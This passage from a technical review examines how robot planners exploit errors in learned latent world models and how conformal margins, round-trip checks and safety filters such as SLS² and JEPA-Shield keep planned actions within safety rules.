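The next table gives this failure rate for all thirteen combinations tested. MPPI is a sampling planner similar to the cross-entropy method (CEM), but it gives better candidates more weight in the average.

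| World model | Task | Solved problems lost with CEM | Solved problems lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | 64 of 137 (47%) | – |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | 15 of 178 (8%) | – |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
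| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 3 of 48 (6%) | – |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 0 of 46 | – |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0 of 50 | – |

Exploitation was severe in some combinations and absent in others, which the theorem about inverted pairs can't predict.

The model's own output was almost useless for detecting failing plans. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube at separating failing plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures of how unusual the predicted states were did little better. For nearly all the adversarial plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

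Tian's team traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal. However, the model underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the planner found oversized actions that exploited this. Early in the search, differences in predicted cost still mostly reflected real differences between plans. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but by round 20 only 44% did.

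### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' repair tests whether a plan's actions agree with the movement that the model predicts. A small network $g$ looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the actions that would lead from one to the other. These world models take actions in blocks of five, and many different blocks connect the same two states, so the network estimates only the sum of the block, $s(a_t)$. For a plan with $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

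$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the original predicted cost, $\sigma$ is the spread of each quantity over the current candidates, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The check doesn't have to identify adversarial plans reliably. It works if their extra mismatch outweighs the advantage in predicted cost that they gain from the model's errors.

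The table compares success rates for plans that the agent carried out without replanning.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Keep actions within the training range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – | – |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Correct the training labels | 82% | – | – |

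The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on these tasks. It helped less with replanning, raising success from 70% to 81% on Cube but only from 88% to 89% on Wall, where the released planner stops after 10 rounds, before its plans get worse. Where there is little to repair, the check can also reduce success, which fell from 100% to 92% on PointMaze and from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T, so it makes sense to measure the failure rate before adding it.

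### Separating search errors from model errors

A planner can also fail because its search misses a good plan that the model would have scored correctly. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a second planner with the same model, cost and number of rollouts to estimate how often the search causes the failure. If the second planner succeeds where the first failed, the model didn't make that failure unavoidable.

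The released planner samples the five actions in a block independently, so they partly cancel out and the agent rarely tries a long movement in one direction. The second planner differs only in that it samples one action per block and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 runs with three world models, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for chance.

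This doesn't mean that exploitation caused fewer than half of the failures, because Yin and colleagues count both missing a good plan and returning a plan that the model overrates as search error. They saw the second when they made the same change to a planner that executes its best-scoring sample instead of an average. That planner's successes on Push-T dropped from 52 to 34 of 96 runs. In the 24 runs they examined closely, 35.4% of its planned movements were outside the training range, and the median cost it reached was 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. With CEM, which executes an average, only 0.7% of movements were outside the range, and the predicted and actual costs nearly matched.

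Averaging seems to protect against a single outlier sample, but it didn't prevent the adversarial plans on Wall, which were also averages. The two studies are compatible because Yin's team changed which plans the search tried, while Tian's team ran the search longer.

### Penalising unfamiliar plans or changing the cost

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on a planner for self-driving cars, distinguishes two responses to model errors. One is to keep the planner where the model is reliable, for example by training several predictors and penalising plans on which they disagree. The other is to collect data where the model is unreliable.

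Disagreement is a weak signal when all the predictors make the same mistake. That may be why it reached only 61% on Wall, where the fault was in the training data. *When World Models Lie* reports a similar failure in the safety filter from Seo and colleagues, which treats highly uncertain predictions as failures. A simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors still agreed with each other, and the car crashed.

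The same filter could also be too cautious. When a robot arm had to carry a globe past a vase under altered conditions, the filter had the fewest failures of those tested, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. A penalty on unfamiliar plans has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors without ruling out most useful actions. Disagreement alone doesn't show how large those errors are.

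Collecting more data can be dangerous, since exploring unfamiliar situations in a car means having accidents. *SAFER* instead stages failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and then refits the model on the states the planner reaches. Those states matter most for exploitation, and ordinary training data may contain few of them.

Other remedies change the cost. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, give an example in which the search found a plan with a lower latent cost than an expert's, but with a largest action 2.32 times the expert's. They added a second cost, which decodes the predicted final states into quantities such as an object's position and compares them with the goal, so a plan has to score well on both. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but the new planner also started from a network trained on expert actions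 and used gradients, so the second cost may explain only part of the gain. Both costs also depend on the same prediction, so if the model wrongly predicts that the cup will miss the laptop, the decoded position will be wrong too.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) retrained the cost on the planner's own experience. They started with easy problems close to the goal, where raw latent distance works well. They then trained a small network to assign lower costs to later images in a successful run than to earlier ones, and gradually moved the starting positions further out. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze. In the two-room cases where a wall blocked the straight path to the goal, successes rose from 4 of 23 to 22 of 23.

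This method would make a poor safety cost by itself. A run that carries water over a laptop and reaches the table counts as a success, so training would lower the cost of the images along that route.

### What carries over to safety costs

Most of these experiments measured whether an agent reached a goal, but the same mechanism should apply to safety costs, because a planner favours underestimates in any number it minimises. A hard constraint doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the planner rejects every plan that it predicts will pass over the laptop, but the model wrongly predicts that one unsafe plan will go round it. If that plan has a task cost of 2 and the safe plans have a task cost of 5, the planner will choose the unsafe one. Breaking a rule often makes a task easier, so wrongly accepted plans will often have a lower task cost than safe ones.

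If a model underestimates the safety cost of every plan by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the plans correctly, but a fixed threshold would accept plans that it should reject. This shared error, which Min and colleagues found to be large in most models, could therefore harm a hard constraint more than a goal cost.

The flaw in latent distance may do less harm in a rule about keeping away from something than in a goal cost. Such a rule mainly needs to work nearby, while a goal cost has to guide the planner from far away, where Singh found latent distance almost useless. But in the AnySafe experiments, the filter missed nearly half of the unsafe states when it used raw latent states without a trained measure of similarity.

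These remedies may not work for safety costs. The round-trip check compares a plan's actions with its predicted movement, so if the model predicts the arm's movement correctly but leaves out the laptop, the plan gets no penalty. Singh's result suggests that failure classifiers trained on photographs of real spills may also be unreliable, since the planner will apply them to predicted spills. Replanning rescued many goal-directed runs on Wall, but it can't undo a spill.

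*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) provides the most direct measurements on a safety constraint. A network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state, and the planner had to keep every predicted step outside a safety margin. Younger tested this on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, ending each run at the first violation. In the easier task, 57% of runs ended in a violation with no margin and 7% with a half-metre margin, though the larger margin also eliminated most of the reward. In the harder task, which has more obstacles, violations fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a small one, then rose to 43% at half a metre, where the planner often found no plan that satisfied the constraint.

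Exploitation doesn't seem to have caused most of these violations. With margins of at least 10 centimetres, 93% to 98% of them came within ten steps of a plan that the model had predicted would break the constraint. The planner carried out such plans because it had found nothing better and had no fallback.

Violations without a warning, which are closer to what exploitation would produce, were rare. Two sampling planners had 5 and 6 of them in 720 runs each, and 7 and 13 when they used 128 times as many samples. If planners exploit errors in the safety cost, more search should increase these violations, but the numbers are too small to be sure. They also leave out runs with no margin, where a small underestimate would do the most damage. Younger also looked for extra exploitation by a gradient-based planner and found none, but that comparison concerned predicted reward, not safety.

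These conditions were favourable for the safety cost because the robot's sensors measured the distance to hazards directly and the robot had only two controls. A planner that has to recognise hazards from camera images might have more errors to exploit.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues recommend testing whether optimisation actively selects plans on which the model is uncertain or known to be wrong, and comparing predicted violations with actual ones. Tian's method could do this for a safety rule by executing the plan after every round of the search and recording both its predicted and actual safety costs. None of these studies did so. The test would have to run in a simulator or with harmless substitutes, because it involves deliberately executing plans that may break the rule.

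## Missing information and margins for prediction error

Some safety costs are wrong however well the planner searches, because the world model's state lacks information that the safety rule depends on. For example, wax at 65°C can look much the same in a colour image as wax at 75°C. If the latent state comes only from colour images, no penalty weight can make a planner reliably enforce a limit of 72°C. If the state contains the relevant information but the model predicts it imprecisely, an engineer can measure how large the errors typically are and keep the robot at least that far from danger.

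### Violations that a robot can't see or can't foresee

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the robot is breaking the rule now. In a prediction gap, a violation is obvious once it happens, but the observations don't show that it is coming.

To study estimation gaps, they had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The rule was to keep the wax below 72°C, and an infrared camera supplied the labels. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, then built a safety filter on each. The task policy held the pan still, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter did so in 3.

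In an experiment on prediction gaps, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. More than five visible grains counted as a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only the camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

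An estimation gap can even lead a filter to hide a violation instead of preventing it. In a simulation by the same team, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. Colour images show the damage only after the vehicle has driven off. The filter trained on these images alone learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it kept overheating but never looked burnt. The filter trained on both colour and infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

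### A measure of observability

Kim's team measured how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$ with mutual information:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing $I(Y;X)$ by $H(Y)$ gives a score between 0, when the observation contains no information about the label, and 1, when it fully determines the label. The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute, so the team trained a simple classifier on the encoded observations and used its average error (the cross-entropy) instead. The resulting score is a lower bound on the true one, so a low score could also result from a poor encoder or classifier.

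| Task | Sensor | Observability score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Wax | Infrared camera | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 97.9% |
| Rice | Colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Rice | Touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Rice | Both | 0.968 | 99.5% |

Accuracy makes the colour camera look much better on the wax task than it is. If only 10% of images showed overheated wax, a classifier that called every image safe would be 90% accurate, but its predictions would contain no information.

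The score doesn't detect prediction gaps. The colour camera scores 0.962 on the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see, so Kim's team also rolled out each world model for 16 steps on new recordings and checked the predicted safety labels. On the rice task, the camera-only model was right in 98.2% of cases and the model with touch in 98.5%. These averages are close because most cases were easy, but where the two models disagreed, the camera-only model was right only 25% of the time.

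### Remedies for the two gaps

An infrared camera on the robot would close the estimation gap for the wax. Kim's team also tried a method that needs infrared images only during training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the true success rate could still be as low as about 80%.

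This training can't add temperature information to the colour images, and the observability score stayed low, at 0.15. The filter learned how to intervene but not when. On an infrared brightness scale where 0.75 corresponds to 72°C, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a wide spread. The filter given infrared images intervened at 0.70, much closer to the limit.

In the rice experiment, the team kept the world model unchanged and used conformal prediction to set the spill probability at which the filter takes over. They calibrated this threshold on 50 runs that ended in a spill, aiming to accept at most 12% of spill-causing actions. The resulting threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

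| World model | Full bottle: robot poured | Empty bottle: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, but the camera-only filter did so by stopping most pours, whether or not they would have spilled rice. It stopped 86% of pours that would have spilled and 82% of pours from an empty bottle. The 12% target relies on new spill-causing runs being exchangeable with the 50 old ones, which is plausible here because the same policy poured in both cases.

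### How much caution an encoder forces on a filter

The camera-only filter was too cautious because full and empty bottles look the same. An encoder can cause the same problem by discarding information the camera recorded. If the encoder maps a safe situation and an unsafe one to the same latent state, a filter that uses only that state must either accept both or reject both.

Mootz and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call overlap. They take recorded actions that are already labelled safe or hazardous, then group those with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards,

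$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe actions, and 0, 1 and 20 hazards, respectively. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a hazard only by refusing its whole cell, so to avoid every hazard it must refuse the second and third cells. It then refuses 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. The proof that no such filter can do better uses the same reasoning.

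The team computed the overlap for the maze experiment described earlier, in which a filter with a separate safety encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two filters. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The last column shows how many safe actions each filter rejected when it could accept at most 0.2% of hazards, compared with 2% in the main tests.

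| Encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 0% | 66.8% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 64.3% |
| Separate, trained on safety labels alone | 44–46% | 86% | 28.0% |

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had dropped almost all information about it. The model's filter made the same decision in both scenes of all 600 pairs, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. A better classifier could not have fixed this. The separate encoder could, because it worked directly from the images, but it could not have recovered a temperature that the images didn't show.

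The overlap is mainly useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size. It does not predict how many safe actions a real filter will refuse, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell. This is why the filter on the world model's own encoder refused only about 30% of safe actions at the 2% target. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the world model's own encoder and to 37% for the separate one.

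A classifier can also perform worse even when it has the information it needs. At the 2% target, the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, compared with 16.1% with the separate encoder. The encoder presumably put the information in a form that was easier to use. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the team trained each of the two higher-overlap encoders only once.

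Mootz and colleagues prove that, from a state where braking still works, the calibrated filter leaves the set of such states in one step with a probability of at most 2%. The proof assumes that:

- new hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards;
- the engineers fixed the encoder and classifier before calibration;
- the ball's motion is deterministic, and braking never takes it from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one.

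The limit applies to each step, so the risk can add up over a long run.

### When no margin is large enough

Engineers usually deal with imprecise predictions by adding a margin. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that this can fail completely when the encoder discards information needed to check a safety rule. In its example, a cart must balance a pole while staying on a four-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. The pole's motion doesn't depend on either, so the latent model can predict its own states perfectly.

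In one experiment, two carts started with their poles at the same angle. One cart was still at the centre of the track, and the other was moving, 1.5 metres from the centre. The latent states and actions were identical throughout both runs, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish such runs, and no safety function of the latent state can be correct for every possible run.

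When the hidden part of the system settles down by itself, a finite margin can work. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety value of the physical state $x$, where a negative value means a violation. The paper proves that

$$h(x) \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right).$$

The first term covers prediction error. $\gamma$ is the latent model's largest error in predicting how the latent state moves, $L$ is the steepest slope of the latent safety function, and $\alpha$ limits how fast the controller lets that function fall. The second term, $\bar D$, covers missing information and is the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and other states that the encoder can't distinguish from it. For the cart with the pole-only encoder, $\bar D$ is infinite.

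The bound assumes that the run starts in the set the latent safety function certifies, that the controller keeps to the limit $\alpha$, and that the function doesn't overestimate the safety of the reference states. Because the bound is below zero, the filter rules out violations only if an engineer builds the margin into it.

The team also trained 60 small encoders on the cart problem, half of them with the added task of recovering the cart's position from the latent state. This task cut the median estimate of $\bar D$ from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge. If the estimates were exact, 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the task left room for a region that the bound could certify. Of the 30 trained without it, one let the cart leave the track in the tests, and none of the other 29 left room for such a region. Prediction error did not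 help identify the better encoders, as it was slightly larger for them on average. The 59 encoders that did not fail all kept the cart on the track, so among them the added task changed what a margin could establish but not how the carts behaved.

### Turning measured error into a margin

The simplest margins apply when the model predicts physical positions. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, describe a method that works with any planner. They collect sample planning problems, carry out plans on the real system and compare the real positions $x_t$ with the predicted ones $\hat x_t$. Each problem $\mathcal{M}$ gets a single score, which is the largest error at any time in any plan that solves the problem according to the model:

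$$R(\mathcal{M}) = \sup_{\text{plans}}\ \max_t\ \|x_t - \hat x_t\|.$$

Conformal prediction then gives a distance $q$ that the score for a new problem exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The planner enlarges every obstacle by $q$ and shrinks the goal area by $q$. If $q$ is 6 centimetres, the planner keeps the cup at least 6 centimetres further from the laptop than the rule requires. But the margins on either side would close a 10-centimetre gap between two laptops, so the planner would have to find another route or give up.

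Any plan that solves the tightened problem also works on the real system with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. The probability is an average over problems, so plans for one unusual kitchen could fail far more often.

Taking the largest error over all plans matters because a planner doesn't choose plans at random. A margin based on typical plans might not cover the plan whose error most exaggerates how good it is. A score that includes every plan does cover it, but nobody can execute every plan, so Natraj and colleagues approximate the score with a finite set, which leaves the coverage slightly incomplete.

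### SLS²: margins in latent space

A distance of 6 centimetres has no direct meaning in a latent space, where errors may be large in some directions and tiny in others. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) handle this with a planner called SLS², which uses a deliberately compact world model. For two of the three safety tasks, the model's state consists of 12 numbers from the current image and the change in each since the previous image, compared with about 75,000 numbers in DINO-WM.

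The planner builds its margins in four steps.

1. On calibration data, the team computes the error $e$ between each predicted latent state and the encoded real one. A matrix $\Sigma$ describes which directions tend to have large errors, and each error gets the score $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$.
2. Conformal prediction sets a limit $q$ on this score, which defines an ellipsoid of likely errors around each prediction. For a total error rate of $\delta$ over $T$ steps, each step gets $\delta/T$. A 10% rate over ten steps therefore allows 1% per step.
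3. The planner works out how errors build up and chooses corrections that will push the robot back towards the planned path. The result is a tube of possible states around the plan.
4. A classifier gives each latent state a safety score $c$, with higher values for safer states. The planner requires every planned state $\hat z_k$ to satisfy

$$c(\hat z_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k,$$

where $\eta$ is a calibrated allowance for the classifier's own mistakes and $\tau_k$ is an estimate of how far the score could fall within the tube at step $k$.

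The corrections keep the tube from growing too wide. Suppose the state is a single number and each prediction can be off by up to 0.1. Without corrections, the errors can add up, and the tube reaches 1.0 on either side after ten steps. If the controller halves any deviation at every step, the tube stays within 0.2 on either side, because $0.1 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 0.2$.

SLS² also keeps the whole tube inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states, so that the planner doesn't rely on error estimates from unfamiliar situations.

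The team tested SLS² in simulation on three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope over a bump without touching it. Each cell shows the percentage of runs that were safe, then the percentage that were safe and reached the goal.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
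|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 / 100 | 94.3 / 94.3 | 100 / 88.6 |
| Same constraint, no tube | 100 / 97.2 | 30.6 / 27.8 | 69.4 / 61.1 |
| Latent safety filter | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 37.1 / 37.1 |
| Penalty for leaving familiar safe states | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 57.2 / 57.2 |
| No safety constraint | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54.3 / 54.3 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows the same planner checking only its predicted path. The tube raised the share of safe runs in Cube from 30.6% to 94.3% and increased the computing time per step by less than a tenth. The safety filter, which follows the method of Nakamura and colleagues, may be a weak baseline. In Rope it was less safe than having no constraint, which suggests that its value function had not learned the task.

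Nath and colleagues prove that the real latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that prediction errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors. It also assumes that the ellipsoids along the planned path cover the likely errors at the states the robot reaches, and that the corrections work for every error inside those ellipsoids. The classifier has a separate error rate, so the chance of breaking the rule can be higher than $\delta$.

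There are reasons to trust the test results more than the guarantee. The error rate was 10% for Reacher and Cube but 40% for Rope. Even if 40% refers to a whole plan, the guarantee for Rope is only 60%, far below the 100% that the planner achieved. The method also requires held-out calibration data, but according to the appendix, these data came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the model had already trained on those transitions, its errors on them would be too small, and so would the margins. The team also tried the rope task with real arms, but without the planner's safety constraints.

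### JEPA-Shield: margins in physical space

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) instead converts the predictions into physical positions before checking any rule. The task is to park a car, or a tractor with a trailer, using overhead images. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the permitted area, and the trailer must not jackknife.

The world model, LeWorldModel, stays unchanged after training. One added network converts its predicted latent states into the vehicle's future position and heading, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. To calibrate the margins, the team compared predicted and real motion in 1,000 recorded runs. Each run's score is its largest error at any time in any coordinate, after dividing each error by the largest one in the training data for the same time step and coordinate:

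$$R = \max_{h,d}\ \frac{|x_{h,d} - \hat x_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}}.$$

Here $h$ is the time step, $d$ is a coordinate such as sideways position or trailer angle, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is that largest training error. Conformal prediction sets a limit $\hat q$ that a new run's score exceeds at most 5% of the time. The margin for each coordinate is $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$, and a plan must satisfy every rule at the worst position within these margins.

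Calculating margins in physical space captures effects of shape that a single safety score might miss. If the predicted angle of a five-metre trailer is off by five degrees, its back end will be about 44 centimetres from its predicted position. The planner therefore has to leave more room behind the tractor, even if the predicted path is almost straight.

Next, a shield checks whether the vehicle could still stop safely. It starts from a backup plan that only stops the vehicle, then tests longer and longer parts of the proposed plan, each followed by a stop. It keeps the longest part that passes before the first failure. The shield checks every candidate during the search. It also checks the final plan, because that plan is an average of the candidates and may be unsafe even when they are all safe.

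The tests covered 96 parking problems in each of three simulated settings. The table shows how often each system parked without a violation.

| System | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car in photorealistic car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| JEPA-Shield without margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| LeWorldModel with a penalty on predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
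| Diffusion Policy, trained on expert runs | 9.4% | 0% | 30.2% |
| DINO-WM with a goal image | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |

JEPA-Shield had no violations in 288 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. Some runs in the first two settings were unsafe without the margins, and 34.4% of the tractor runs were unsafe without the shield.

The system with a penalty on predicted clearance is the closest to an ordinary safety term in a cost function. A network used the predicted latent states to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the cost rose sharply if this distance was negative. The system broke a rule in 36.5% of car runs, 41.7% of tractor runs and 12.5% of runs in the photorealistic car park. A large penalty didn't help when the predicted clearance was wrong.

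### What the JEPA-Shield guarantee covers

The paper proves that a returned plan satisfies the rules with a probability of at least 95%, under four conditions:

- the final plan and its outcome are exchangeable with the calibration runs;
- the backup plan is valid at the start;
- the estimated unsafe areas never make a position look safer than it is;
- the vehicle executes the plan without replanning.

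The guarantee also applies only at checks made every 0.2 seconds, and a vehicle at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres between them.

The tested system doesn't meet the last condition, because it replans after every interval. One successful tractor manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans. If each plan has a 5% chance of leaving its margins, those chances add up to more than 100%, which puts no useful limit on the risk for the whole manoeuvre. The real risk is probably much lower, since the vehicle executes only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan, when prediction errors should be smallest. But the evidence for that comes from the 288 trials, not the proof.

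The condition on unsafe areas is also unproven. The calibration covers errors in predicted motion, but not errors made by the network that marks obstacles. A perfectly predicted path could still pass through an obstacle that the network missed.

No published test compares JEPA-Shield and SLS² on the same tasks, and the two methods suit different rules. JEPA-Shield's margins are in metres and degrees, and an engineer can change a permitted distance without training a new classifier, but it works only for rules about position and shape. SLS² could in principle enforce any rule whose violations a classifier can recognise in the latent state, such as a rule against spilling, although its three test rules were also about position.

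### When the planner changes the errors

JEPA-Shield's calibration runs used actions from experts and existing controllers, but its margins must cover plans that its own search selects. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that the selected plan must satisfy the exchangeability condition. A planner that tends to select plans with underestimated risks, as in the exploitation experiments, could violate this condition.

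The problem is worse when people or other robots react to the planner. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy change breaks exchangeability, because the others respond differently to the new policy. The paper's method widens the old margin in proportion to the size of the policy change. Small updates then need little extra margin, provided the engineers know how strongly the others can react.

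Changing the margin can itself increase prediction error. If a delivery robot starts leaving pedestrians more space, they may begin to cut in front of it, and its predictions of where they will walk become less accurate. The robot then needs a new margin, which may change the pedestrians' behaviour again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) treats this as a loop and recalibrates the margin on new data after each change in the robot's behaviour.

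## Keeping rules valid when the model or the setting changes

Recalibration can restore a margin when a robot's own behaviour changes its prediction errors. Other changes affect more of an encoded rule than its margin, such as a new encoder, a wet floor, a move to a new building, or people changing their minds about what the rule should cover. The planner gives no warning when such a change makes a rule invalid, because it still returns the plan with the lowest cost.

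### Four kinds of change

Suppose an update gives the cup-carrying robot a new encoder, and every task cost becomes ten times as large. Route A's task cost rises from 2 to 20 and Route B's from 5 to 50. With the old penalty weight of 4, Route A costs 24 in total and Route B costs 50, so the robot carries water over the laptop again. This can happen even if the predictions and the safety cost are both perfect. The weight would now have to be above 30 for the robot to choose Route B. If the task cost is a squared distance in latent space, as in DINO-WM, stretching that space by a factor of about 3.2 makes the cost ten times as large.

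Automatic tuning would eventually correct the weight, but with the step size and budget from the earlier example, the robot would make 28 trips over the laptop before the weight passed 30. An engineer could instead scale the penalty by the spread of task costs among the candidate plans. This cancels the change if the new encoder stretches all distances by the same factor, but wouldn't help if it stretched some much more than others.

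A hard constraint survives the rescaling, because it ignores the size of the task cost. But it needs a detector that recognises forbidden states, and a new encoder can break the detector while leaving the task cost untouched. Suppose the new encoder produces the old latent states rotated by a matrix $R$, so that $z' = Rz$. Distances to the goal stay the same:

$$\|Rz - Rz_g\| = \|z - z_g\|.$$

If the new world model predicts as well as the old one, the robot performs its task exactly as before. But a detector $\ell$ trained on the old states now computes $\ell(Rz)$ instead of $\ell(z)$, which could give almost any answer. Measuring task success would not reveal the fault.

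Sometimes the encoder stays the same but the robot's motion changes. A robot moving at 1 metre per second can stop in 25 centimetres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. On a wet floor, where it brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre. A classifier that recognises collisions still works. But the safety value function, which should identify states from which a collision is inevitable, now misses some of them, and a margin calibrated on dry floors is probably too small.

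When the robot moves from a kitchen to a laboratory, the classifier has to process unfamiliar equipment, and new situations are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. The VLWM critic's drop from 96.9% to 50.0% on outside data suggests that written plans have the same problem. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a vehicle must detect when visibility or road conditions have moved beyond the limits assumed in testing and also work out what the change means for safe operation.

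The rule itself can also change. A hospital might extend a rule about laptops to infusion pumps, or exempt sealed bottles from it. The world model may be as accurate as before, but the rule's text, the training labels and any classifier trained on them are out of date. AnySafe takes its rules at run time, so a user can make some of these changes by supplying a new image, without retraining the filter.

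| Change | Parts most likely to fail | Parts most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder | Penalty weight, classifier, thresholds and margins in latent units | Rule text, labelled images, permitted distances in metres |
| New dynamics | Safety value function, margin for prediction error | Rule text, classifier for failures visible in an image |
| New domain | Classifier, calibrated thresholds, sometimes the weight | Rule text, if the hazards are the same |
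| New meaning or scope | Rule text, labels, classifier | Encoder and dynamics, if they represent the new hazard |

A new encoder invalidates the parts of a rule that describe the model's internal numbers, but not the parts that describe the world directly. The labelled images are therefore worth keeping along with the classifier trained on them, because an engineer can run the same images through the new encoder and train a replacement classifier.

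### A fixed cost on changing states

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, but its input is a learned state, and the world model keeps learning, so what a fixed formula penalises can change. Suppose the fortieth number in the latent state tracks water near electronics this month and the brightness of the room next month. An immutable term that penalises the fortieth number will then penalise bright rooms.

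Cost terms tied to a sensor mostly avoid this problem. A battery gauge measures the same thing however the world model changes. The planner still has to predict the reading, but the robot can keep retraining that prediction against the real gauge without human labels. LeCun's proposed terms about people, such as finding human pain unpleasant, have no sensor to measure them. They need a network trained on human judgements, and updating the world model can make that network invalid.

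Labelling is also harder if people have to judge latent states instead of images, because a latent state may reflect which aspects of a scene the model has picked out. If a scene shows someone who is physically comfortable but upset, a state that represents only the comfort might deserve a low cost, while one that represents the distress deserves a high cost.

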